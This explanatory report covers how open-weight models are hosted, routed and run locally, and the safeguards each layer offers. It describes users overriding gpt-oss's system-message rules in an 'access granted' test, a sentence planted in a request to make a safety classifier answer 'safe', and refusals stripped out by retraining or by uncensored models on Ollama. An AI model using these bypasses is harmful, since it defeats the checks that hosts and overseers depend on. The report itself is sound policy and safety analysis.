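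In August 2026 OpenAI began testing an alternative, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. The system looks for patterns across related requests, either on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI storage encrypted with keys the customer controls. According to Channel Insider, if the system finds something suspicious, OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity but not the prompts or responses. This could preserve more privacy than 30 days of logs, but it would make false alarms harder for OpenAI to recognise. An open-weight host could build a similar system, though the terms of Together, DeepInfra and OpenRouter don't describe one. These hosts would also have trouble enforcing it. OpenAI can make monitoring a condition of using its closed models, but a customer who disliked that condition at an open-weight host could use the same model at another host.

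Zero-retention promises differ in their exceptions. Together asks customers in their privacy settings whether it may store prompts, and choosing "No" turns on zero retention from that moment. That clause lists no exception for investigating abuse. Together can still exercise its right to monitor these customers, but only by using requests as they pass through and usage data, such as logs and performance figures, which excludes the text. Usage data can reveal a sudden jump in volume or a group of accounts that behave alike, but not whether a customer is writing a novel or committing fraud.

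DeepInfra promises zero retention to everyone who uses the models it runs itself, except for records it needs to comply with the law or to respond to fraud, security incidents and abuse. DeepInfra's *Data privacy*, an undated page online on 31 May 2026, says that prompts stay in memory only while the model is working. It also says the company may log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. These exceptions allow DeepInfra to investigate a suspicious customer, but only if something other than stored text first draws its attention. Fireworks also stores nothing by default when customers use open models, according to ConductAtlas.

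DeepInfra's promises are much like those of abliteration.ai, a host that markets itself very differently and shares its name with a technique for removing a model's refusals by editing its weights. In *Zero Retention* (2026), updated on 22 January, abliteration.ai says it keeps token counts, timestamps, error codes and billing details, but by default no prompts, answers or images. Its only stated purposes for keeping data are billing and reliability. DeepInfra's promise differs mainly in allowing it to keep records of abuse. Zero retention alone is therefore a poor sign of whether a host is permissive, because businesses with ordinary confidentiality needs want it as much as people with something to hide.

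OpenRouter lets customers choose how much monitoring to accept. When a self-serve customer turns on zero retention, OpenRouter still allows services with Safety Retention unless the customer excludes them. Enterprise accounts exclude them by default. Excluding these services makes some models unavailable, but any customer can do it, including those whom abuse monitoring is meant to catch. If OpenRouter can't establish a host's policy, it assumes that the host keeps prompts and trains on them. This is a sensible rule for protecting privacy, but OpenRouter still relies largely on what hosts tell it.

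### One request through a router

A companion app might run on Gemma 4 31B through its developer's account with OpenRouter, which can send the app's requests to DeepInfra or another host. A user of the app might then ask for a poison that a doctor would not detect.

The app has whatever user details it collected at sign-up, perhaps an email address and a card number. It sends the prompt to OpenRouter with a secret key that identifies the developer's account. OpenRouter has the developer's contact and payment details, but not necessarily any information about the user. It screens the text for child sexual abuse material and malware, but a question about poison doesn't trigger either check. It then forwards the prompt to DeepInfra.

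DeepInfra has the full text of the request but the least information about who wrote it. The request normally arrives through OpenRouter, which tries to pass on the country it came from but warns that the country may be wrong. If the app's developer has connected its own DeepInfra account to OpenRouter, DeepInfra can identify the developer but not the user. Unless the app or DeepInfra has added a filter, only Gemma's own refusal can keep the user from getting an answer. DeepInfra sends back whatever the model produces and deletes the text from memory.

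Each company can ban only its own customer. The app developer can close the user's account. OpenRouter can suspend the app developer's account or cut off its access to a single model, either on its own suspicion or because the model's provider asks. DeepInfra could ask OpenRouter to do this. It could also suspend OpenRouter, but that would be an extreme response to one person's question, because it would stop every application that reaches DeepInfra through the router. OpenRouter holds the app developer responsible for everything its users do, so the developer has a strong reason to police them. However, the developer may lack the skill or staff to do so, and a banned user can sign up again with a new address.

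If the police asked about the conversation a month later, DeepInfra would probably have deleted the text, and OpenRouter would never have stored it unless the developer had opted in. OpenRouter could use its metadata to confirm that the developer's account sent a prompt of a certain length to Gemma at a certain time, and it does not let customers delete these activity logs. Only the app might still have both the text and the user's name, and only if its developer decided to keep them.

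### Testing whether a host enforces its rules

The direct way to find out what a host's safeguards do is to send harmful requests and count the refusals. A fair test would send the same prompts to each host and to a reference copy of the weights, run at the same precision and without filters:

effect of the host's filter = refusal rate at the host − refusal rate of the reference copy

The reference copy is needed because Gemma or gpt-oss would refuse many of the prompts on any machine, so those refusals don't show that a host has added safeguards. The other settings would also have to match between the host and the reference copy. Counting refusals would still not show whether the host monitors behavior across requests. To test that, a tester would have to behave like an abusive customer for weeks and record whether the host suspended the account.

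The hosts' terms restrict this kind of research. OpenRouter forbids red teaming, including jailbreaking, without written approval. It often decides on requests within five business days and warns that unauthorised testers are likely to lose access. Together bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking" and testing the service for vulnerabilities. DeepInfra allows vulnerability tests only with its written consent. Sending a list of plainly harmful prompts may or may not count as a vulnerability test, so a cautious researcher would ask first. But a host that knows a test is coming may watch that account more carefully than others.

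Anyone can avoid these restrictions by downloading the weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. Testing the downloaded weights measures how often the model refuses, but doesn't measure anything about the company that sells access to it.

### What people do with hosted open-weight models

OpenRouter's traffic gives some idea of what hosts are asked to police. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. They had metadata for billions of requests but no access to the text. Most of their results cover November 2024 to November 2025. Over that period, open-weight models rose to about a third of all tokens, and DeepSeek's were the most used of these.

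To classify requests by topic, OpenRouter randomly sampled about 0.25% of prompts and responses. Software sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt to a Google service that assigns topics, such as programming or role-playing games, each with a confidence score. OpenRouter dropped topics that scored below 0.5, and the researchers grouped the rest into broader categories. The topic data begin only in May 2025.

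About 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed were for roleplay, meaning interactive fiction, games and conversations with invented characters. Programming accounted for another 15 to 20%, and translation, factual questions and education made up smaller shares. Across all models, open and closed, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year.

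Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract roleplay because they are often less constrained by content filters. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the metadata. Price may also matter, since open models are cheaper and roleplay uses many tokens. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But the researchers describe hobbyists as very sensitive to cost, and hobbyists probably account for much of the roleplay.

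Some of this traffic may break hosts' rules. Across open and closed models, about 15% of roleplay tokens were labeled as adult content. Together forbids obscene and pornographic material, so a strict reading of its terms would exclude at least some of this content. The study does not break these figures down by host, so it is unclear whether Together served any of it.

The category figures are also uncertain because the classifier used only the first thousand characters of a prompt, roughly 250 tokens of English, while the average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens by late 2025. It therefore categorized many requests by their opening lines, which in an application are often standing instructions from the developer. Roleplay made up about 33% of tokens for Chinese open models as a group, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for DeepSeek, by far the largest Chinese family, where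 roleplay, casual chat and entertainment together often exceeded two thirds. The difference may be partly because DeepSeek's figure covers a broader category and because usage changed over the period.

The study is even weaker as evidence about misuse. Its categories are based on subject, not purpose, so a request for malware would probably count as programming. Measuring shares of tokens also gives long conversations more weight than short ones, and a dangerous question can be short. The researchers say the tagging covered only customers who agreed to share data for a discount, and people planning harm are unlikely to agree. OpenRouter's current terms let it categorise anyone's prompts anonymously, which should reduce that bias in later figures.

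The study also leaves out everyone who runs a model without a router. Small models lost share on OpenRouter during the year, but Aubakirova and colleagues warn that total use of small models may have grown, because these are the models people most often run themselves.

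## gpt-oss: safeguards offered for others to run

A developer can influence how others run an open-weight model mainly before publication, when it decides what to train the model on, how to test it, which companies get it early and what tools to publish for them. OpenAI documented all of these choices for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it released on 5 August 2025 as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

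### The launch

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 GB. OpenAI published both with most of their weights already quantised to about 4 bits, so users have less reason to download a third party's quantised copy than they do with Gemma.

OpenAI named 14 platforms it had worked with before the launch. They included inference hosts (Azure, AWS, Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten, Databricks and Cloudflare), the router OpenRouter, the hub Hugging Face, and Ollama and LM Studio for home computers. Microsoft also brought the smaller model to Windows. OpenAI offered a public playground for trying the models but did not put them in ChatGPT or its API. It left serving gpt-oss almost entirely to others, whereas DeepSeek had competed with other hosts of R1 from the start.

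Early access gave OpenAI a chance to influence these companies, and OpenAI used it at least partly to get the models running correctly. It published code for the conversation format that gpt-oss expects. Even so, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, warned at launch that correctness varied between hosts, as ndurner reported in *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*. The launch announcement does not mention any filter or monitoring that partners had to provide.

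### What OpenAI leaves to hosts and developers

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers and businesses "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around the models OpenAI serves itself. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because gpt-oss would become part of many systems that other people build and maintain.

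OpenAI designed one safeguard in gpt-oss's weights specifically for hosts and their customers. It trained the model to prioritize system messages over messages from an application's developer, and developer messages over those from users. A host can put its rules in the system message, and a developer can add rules that users should not be able to override. This works only if the host alone controls the system message. OpenAI warns that developers could use custom messages to get around the model's guardrails if a host handles those messages badly.

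gpt-oss follows this ranking less reliably than OpenAI's closed models do. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say so anyway. gpt-oss-120b resisted in 78% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 64%, against 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar ability. On known jailbreaks, all three gave safe answers at least 96% of the time. The refusals that OpenAI trained into gpt-oss are therefore about as sturdy as o4-mini's, but users can more easily override a rule that a host has written.

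Hosts and developers must also decide how to handle the model's reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users, because the raw reasoning can contain material that the final answer would leave out. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to keep its reasoning inoffensive, because it had found that such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions.

OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss is two sentences long. OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and requires users to comply with applicable law. The policy lists no forbidden uses and sets no duties for hosts, so it adds almost nothing to what the law already requires.

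People can report content that breaks OpenAI's policies through a form on its website, but OpenAI can do little about these reports. On its help page, OpenAI says it does not receive prompts sent to self-hosted copies. It makes an exception for customers of its "managed hosting partners", but does not name these partners or explain what it receives.

### Testing the model with its safeguards removed

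OpenAI also tested how dangerous gpt-oss would be if an attacker removed its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused, although a determined attacker would retrain it first. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing would. This brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

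They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. But it was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, and it scored about 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 in tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models.

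Retraining for hacking had much less effect. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not raise these scores because the original gpt-oss had never refused a task in the tests. Since the tasks were competition puzzles and simulations, the lack of refusals is weak evidence of how gpt-oss handles openly malicious requests, but it suggests that hosts can't count on the model to refuse hacking tasks presented as exercises.

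Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they also used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

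The study does not discuss hosts, but OpenAI considered an attacker who had the weights, had removed the refusals and faced no filter. Its case for release therefore did not depend on hosts adding safeguards against biological or cyber attacks. If the estimates are right, a host that serves gpt-oss without a filter creates no more risk than OpenAI had already accepted.

That reasoning does not extend to fraud, harassment and other common kinds of abuse, which the study did not measure. On OpenAI's set of difficult, realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers about non-violent wrongdoing only 69% of the time. o4-mini did no better, at 66%, but OpenAI can run filters around o4-mini in its own service, while only the host or the application's developer can do that for gpt-oss.

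### Adding a classifier to a host's service

In October 2025 OpenAI released two safety classifiers that others could run, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, both fine-tuned from gpt-oss. A host can use a classifier before and after the main model:

1. A user's request arrives at the host.
2. The classifier compares the request with the host's policy. If the request breaks the policy, the host can refuse without running the main model.
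3. The main model answers any request that passes.
4. The classifier checks the answer, preferably alongside the request, because a list of chemicals may be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another.
5. The host sends the answer, replaces it with a refusal, or sends it and marks the account for review.

Checking the model's answer helps against jailbreaks. A user might disguise a request well enough to fool the classifier, but the answer has to be fairly plain to be useful.

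Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, can do both checks. Meta trained it on conversations labelled according to a fixed list of hazards, and it returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the category of the problem. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text to judge, and reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this lets a company change its rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the classifier. Companies that don't want to write their own policies can start from ready-made ones, such as those for protecting teenagers in the *Teen Safety Policy Pack*.

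The flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports an internal test that counted a text as correct only if the model judged it correctly under several policies at once. The larger classifier scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses internally. A host on a small budget would lose only 2.7 percentage points on this test by choosing the smaller classifier.

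Users can also try to manipulate the classifier, for example by adding a sentence to a request that tells it to answer "safe". When OpenAI repeated the "access granted" test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller version in 51%, each a lower rate than the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't recommend using the classifiers as chatbots. That seems too relaxed, since a host's classifier processes text from people who may want to fool it. But the test used ordinary chat and did not measure how often such tricks would change a classification.

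### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than genuine ones if harmful requests are rare. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on three quantities:

genuine share = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

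Suppose a host receives a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose also that its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures are invented for illustration. The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are genuine. The result changes sharply with the base rate:

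| Harmful requests | Genuine alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A host that blocked every flagged request would turn away about one legitimate request in 100, and some of those customers might move to a host without a filter. At a base rate of one in 1,000, automatic account suspensions could fall mostly on innocent people. Having staff read all 10,940 flagged requests every day would be expensive, and a host that promises zero retention might not be able to keep the requests long enough for staff to read them.

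OpenAI's own services reduce the computation needed for subjects such as biology and self-harm by using two classifiers in sequence. A small, fast one flags anything that might be relevant, and the slower Safety Reasoner then examines only the flagged content. If the slower model in the example confirms 90% of the genuine alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, about 855 genuine and 500 false alarms remain, so 63% are genuine. The slower model processes only 1.1% of the traffic, but 145 of the 1,000 harmful requests now get through instead of 50. The 5% false-alarm rate may also be optimistic, because these are the harmless requests that the small classifier rated most suspicious.

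A host can't use OpenAI's published scores to calculate how many false alarms it would get. On two public datasets, the gpt-oss-safeguard models scored between 79% and 83% on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 depends on how much of the test material is harmful, so a classifier that scores well on a dataset with a lot of abuse could produce mostly false alarms at a host where abuse is rare.

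### The cost of checking, and who pays it

OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches, which adds about 19% to the computing needed for everything else (16 ÷ 84). OpenAI deliberately devotes a lot of computing to safety reasoning at launch and adjusts its policies later, so 16% is high even for OpenAI. A small host could still need a larger proportional increase, because checking every gpt-oss-20b request with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would mean running a second model of the same size.

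OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as slow and compute-intensive but gives no delay in seconds. Checking a request delays the start of the answer. Checking the answer is harder because chatbots usually show text as the model writes it. A host can hold back the whole answer until the check is finished, check it in pieces, or show it immediately and intervene afterwards. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid a delay, so a user may see part of a harmful answer before the system reacts.

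OpenAI's announcement contains little evidence of demand for gpt-oss-safeguard among inference hosts. OpenAI tested the tool with trust and safety specialists at SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and Discord, none of which is mainly an inference host. AWS offers both classifiers on Bedrock as an option for customers, and none of the four services compared earlier describes a broad filter that runs by default. A sample of four is too small to estimate how common classifiers are across the industry.

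Hosts, however, have a fairly clear incentive not to run the classifier. They pay for it and lose customers when it makes mistakes, while most of the benefit goes to people who are neither hosts nor customers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking material from training

Moonshot AI tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro without relying on hosts. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot first offered it through its own apps and API in October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

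The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the additional training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

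It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek:

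| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That 9.5-point loss was only about a sixth of the 57.2 points K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3. Much of the hacking skill evidently came from learning to program well, which Moonshot did not want to undo.

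OpenAI's experience with biology was more discouraging. For gpt-oss, it filtered out dangerous material and roughly halved several biology datasets that it had not halved for o4-mini. When Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, possibly because half of each dataset was enough to learn from.

K3.1 Pro's hacking ability was reduced in the weights themselves, so the reduction is the same at every host. Removing the model's refusals would not give it the skills it didn't learn in training. An attacker would have to teach it those skills, which takes suitable data and enough hardware to retrain a model with nearly three trillion parameters. That is a serious obstacle for an individual, though probably not for a government or a large criminal group.

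An attacker might not bother, since DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher on the same test. Moonshot's stated aim for K3.1 Pro was only to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier reports that Moonshot measured this against closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison doesn't account for the monitoring and bans that come with closed models. It also allows the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues warned about, since the permitted level rises with each new closed model. The UK's AI Security Institute has described the growing cyber abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

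Removing a skill from the weights also takes it away from defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that nobody checks. A host with a classifier could relax it for a security team whose identity it had verified and keep it for everyone else, whereas with K3.1 Pro, the security team and the attacker start with the same reduced model.

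## Ollama: running models on a personal computer

When someone runs a model on a personal computer, there is no host to filter requests, keep records or close an account. Ollama, a program for running models locally, has made this easy for people who know little about AI software. *8.9 Million AI Users* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that 8.9 million developers use Ollama and that it gets a million new installs a week. *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (Open Source For You, 2026) describes the 8.9 million as monthly users, twice as many as in January 2026, and reports that the company has 14 employees. Tunguz's firm had just led an investment in Ollama, so the figures are partly promotional. They may also include customers of Ollama's cloud service, who don't run the models on their own computers.

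### From installation to the first answer

After installing Ollama, the user types one command containing the name of a model. The program then does several jobs before a chat begins:

1. It downloads a package from Ollama's library. Ollama's package for one small version of Meta's Llama 2 contains 3.8 GB of weights at 4 bits, the prompt template, the markers that tell the program when to stop writing, and the licence.
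2. It saves the package on the computer's disk, so the user needs to download it only once.
3. It compares the model's size with the free memory on the graphics card. If the model doesn't fit, Ollama splits it between the card and the computer's ordinary memory, or uses ordinary memory alone.
4. It runs a small server on the computer, which takes requests from the chat window and from other programs on the same machine.
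5. It puts the user's message into the template, runs the model and displays the answer. After five idle minutes it unloads the model.

Running a model by hand requires choosing a quantised file that fits in memory and getting the template right. One common way to install llama.cpp starts with downloading and compiling its source code. Ollama's default settings make most of this knowledge unnecessary. Local use requires no API key, according to Ollama's quickstart guide.

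LM Studio similarly lets people run models on their own computers, through a desktop application. Its *Hub Cloud Services Terms and Conditions* treat that application separately from the company's online hub, which has accounts and its own rules.

### What fits on a home computer

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates the memory a 4-bit model needs on a graphics card as follows:

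memory = parameters × 0.54 bytes + cache + overhead

The 0.54 bytes per parameter include the scaling factors and higher-precision parts of a quantised file. The cache is memory that grows with the conversation. Epoch AI allows about 7.1 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2.1 GB for overhead. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 14.6 + 7.1 + 2.1 = 23.8 GB, which just fits on a gaming card with 24 GB. One with 40 billion needs 30.8 GB and fits on a 32 GB card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090.

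On an ordinary laptop, the model shares memory with the operating system and other open programs. A 16 GB laptop might have 9 GB left for weights, after roughly 4 GB for other software and 3 GB for the model's cache and overhead, which are smaller for a smaller model. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, 9 GB holds about 16 billion parameters. For an 8 GB laptop, the table uses Ollama's guidance.

| Computer | Largest model at 4 bits | Example from Ollama's library |
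|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 8 GB | About 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 7B, a 4.7 GB download |
| Laptop, 16 GB | About 16 billion | Gemma 3 12B, 8.1 GB |
| Gaming card, 24 GB | About 27 billion | Gemma 3 27B, 17 GB |
| Gaming card, 32 GB | About 40 billion | QwQ 32B, 20 GB |

The download sizes come from an earlier version of Ollama's introductory page. The model listed there as DeepSeek-R1 7B is one of the small distilled models, not the R1 that DeepSeek runs in its own app.

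Real files can be larger than the formula predicts. Gemma 3 27B takes up 17 GB instead of 14.6 GB, which leaves room on a 24 GB card for a conversation of about 5,600 tokens under Epoch AI's assumptions. Reasoning models need more memory because they write so much before answering. Epoch AI notes that some produce 20,000 tokens at a time, which would require a cache of about 16 GB. A 24 GB card would then have space for only about 11 billion parameters, unless the user compressed the cache or moved part of the model to ordinary memory, which would slow the model down.

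### How far home models trail the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a model running on one top gaming graphics card, which cost less than $2,500, could match the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Somala and Emberson, who made the estimate, limited the small models to 28 billion parameters while the 24 GB RTX 4090 was the best gaming card, and to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. They collected scores on four measures for the strongest open models under the limit and for the strongest models overall. For each measure, they fitted one straight line to the record-setting small models and another to the record-setting frontier models, then took the average distance between the lines in months.

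The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 7.3 months on a broad knowledge test and 7.4 months on a set of hard science questions. The composite index includes both of those tests, so the three results are not independent. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the lag was 12.4 months. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks and that the real lag may be somewhat longer. The longer lag in LM Arena's user votes fits that warning. Small models were catching up on LM Arena, though, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

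Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, included no newer estimate for home computers in late November 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size were about four months behind closed ones, and in October it estimated that they were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. The gap is presumably wider for models that fit on a gaming graphics card.

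*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) found that the smartest open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Both laptops had 128 GB of memory. The 2026 model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, with many of its weights compressed to about 2 bits each. Few people own such a laptop, but the comparison shows how much open models improved with no increase in memory.

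### Why people run models locally

Privacy is the most obvious reason to run a model locally. The prompts aren't sent to another company, so a breach like the one at DeepSeek can't expose them. Stanford's *Ollama*, a guide for users of the university's Sherlock computing cluster, lists as an advantage that code, data and prompts never leave Stanford's systems. Sherlock is a shared cluster rather than a personal computer, but researchers there use the same program.

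Stanford also lets its researchers download and retrain models. Local copies make experiments easier to repeat too, because the weights don't change unless the researcher changes them, whereas a router may send a repeated experiment to a different copy.

According to Ollama's *Pricing*, running models on one's own hardware is free and unlimited, so a person who already owns a suitable gaming computer pays only for electricity. Buying a graphics card for the purpose is harder to justify on cost. At OpenRouter's prices for Gemma 4 31B, $2,500 would buy between 3 and 31 billion input tokens, which is a lot of text for one person, even allowing for the extra cost of output.

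Local users also do not depend on a provider. Ollama works without an internet connection, and no company can raise the price, withdraw the model or replace it with a version the user likes less. The lack of outside control that gives users these benefits also prevents anyone from monitoring misuse.

### Rules for the program and the library

Ollama's terms of service, last updated in March 2026, cover its software as well as its website and cloud service. Users must be at least 18, obey the law and not transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content". The terms don't define harmful content or mention malware, weapons or sexual images. Ollama can suspend people who break the rules, but it has no way to detect violations when they run models on a home computer.

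The terms include even less about which models people may publish. Ollama removes material that infringes copyright and can ban repeat offenders, but it describes no similar procedure for dangerous models and does not prohibit uncensored ones. Its free plan allows unlimited public models.

The library openly lists uncensored models. Llama 2 Uncensored, which George Sung and Jarrad Hope made from Meta's model, had 2.6 million downloads by June 2026. The training data for Wizard Vicuna Uncensored left out answers containing "alignment / moralizing", according to its Ollama page. Ollama once promoted such models itself. Its *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023) compared answers from the ordinary and uncensored versions of Llama 2 and gave commands for trying several alternatives. Llama 2 Uncensored and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored are both small models from an early generation, so their download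 counts are better evidence of demand for uncensored models than of the danger they pose.

The Llama 2 Uncensored package contains a version of Meta's model that someone has trained to refuse less, along with Meta's acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

Stricter rules for Ollama's library would have a limited effect, because Ollama can also run files directly from Hugging Face, and for those files Hugging Face's moderation matters more than Ollama's. For example, the page for arkonus' *WizardLM 7B uncensored GGUF* gives an Ollama command for running the model and lists LM Studio as another option.

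### What Ollama can see and withdraw

Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company does not collect or have access to prompts and answers processed locally. The company may collect users' IP addresses, the version of the program, the number of requests and information about which models they download. Ollama might therefore know that someone at an address downloaded an uncensored model and that the program there was in heavy use, but not what anyone asked.

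If Ollama deleted a model from its library, new users could no longer get it there, but existing copies would keep working. The company could still restrict those copies through software updates, which Ollama downloads automatically on Windows and macOS and installs when the user restarts the program. In principle, a new version could block a particular model. This would mainly affect people who weren't trying to avoid it, because a determined user could decline the update, stay offline or load the weights in another program.

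Ollama has far more control over its cloud service, which it introduced as a preview in September 2025 (*Cloud models*, 2025). One of the first models was a 480-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose weights alone would take up about 260 GB at 4 bits. Ollama requires an account for cloud models, however the customer connects.

As an inference host, Ollama can limit a customer's usage or suspend the account. It promises not to store prompts or answers, which makes abuse harder to detect, as at other zero-retention hosts. Its privacy policy allows it to share data with outside companies that run models for it. Neither that policy nor the terms of service mentions a filter on prompts or answers. Users who want to be sure that nothing leaves their computer can turn off the cloud features with one setting.

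### Servers left open to the internet

By default, Ollama's local server accepts requests only from the same computer. Changing one setting lets other devices connect, so a laptop can use a model running on a desktop's graphics card. If the desktop is reachable from the internet and the owner has not added a password or firewall, strangers can use the model too.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, counted such servers in 2025. Its researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find machines that used Ollama's usual network port and identified themselves as Ollama. They then sent each one a trivial question to see whether it answered without a password. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reports 1,139 open servers, more than 1,000 of which were found in the first ten minutes. Of the open servers, 36.6% were in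 the United States, 22.5% in China and 8.9% in Germany.

Only 214 of the servers, or 18.8%, answered and had a model running, most often a Mistral or Llama model. Cisco describes the rest as dormant but warns that strangers could load models onto them. Some may already have had models on disk. Ollama unloads idle models after five minutes, so depending on how Cisco checked, these servers could have appeared empty.

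Cisco's total is certainly too low for the whole internet. In an earlier count, Censys, a company that runs its own internet scans, checked all 65,535 ports on each machine. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 exposed servers. More than a quarter did not use Ollama's default port, so a search limited to that port would have missed them.

Censys later worked on a much larger study with SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning that found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% were in China, and that the United States, Germany and France were also among the countries with the most hosts.

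The headline number is much higher than the number of servers open at any one time. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million sightings, or about 24,700 a day. It saw 36% of the hosts only once, while another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, accounted for 76% of the sightings. A stranger could count on finding only this second group again. If the researchers identified hosts by internet address, as is usual in scans, they would also have counted some home computers more than once, because their addresses often change.

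The hosts ran much the same models. Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the largest group, at 26% of hosts, and 72% of the quantised formats used 4 bits. Both figures roughly fit the memory rule for ordinary hardware. SentinelLABS warns that because the models are so similar, one flaw could affect a large share of the servers at once.

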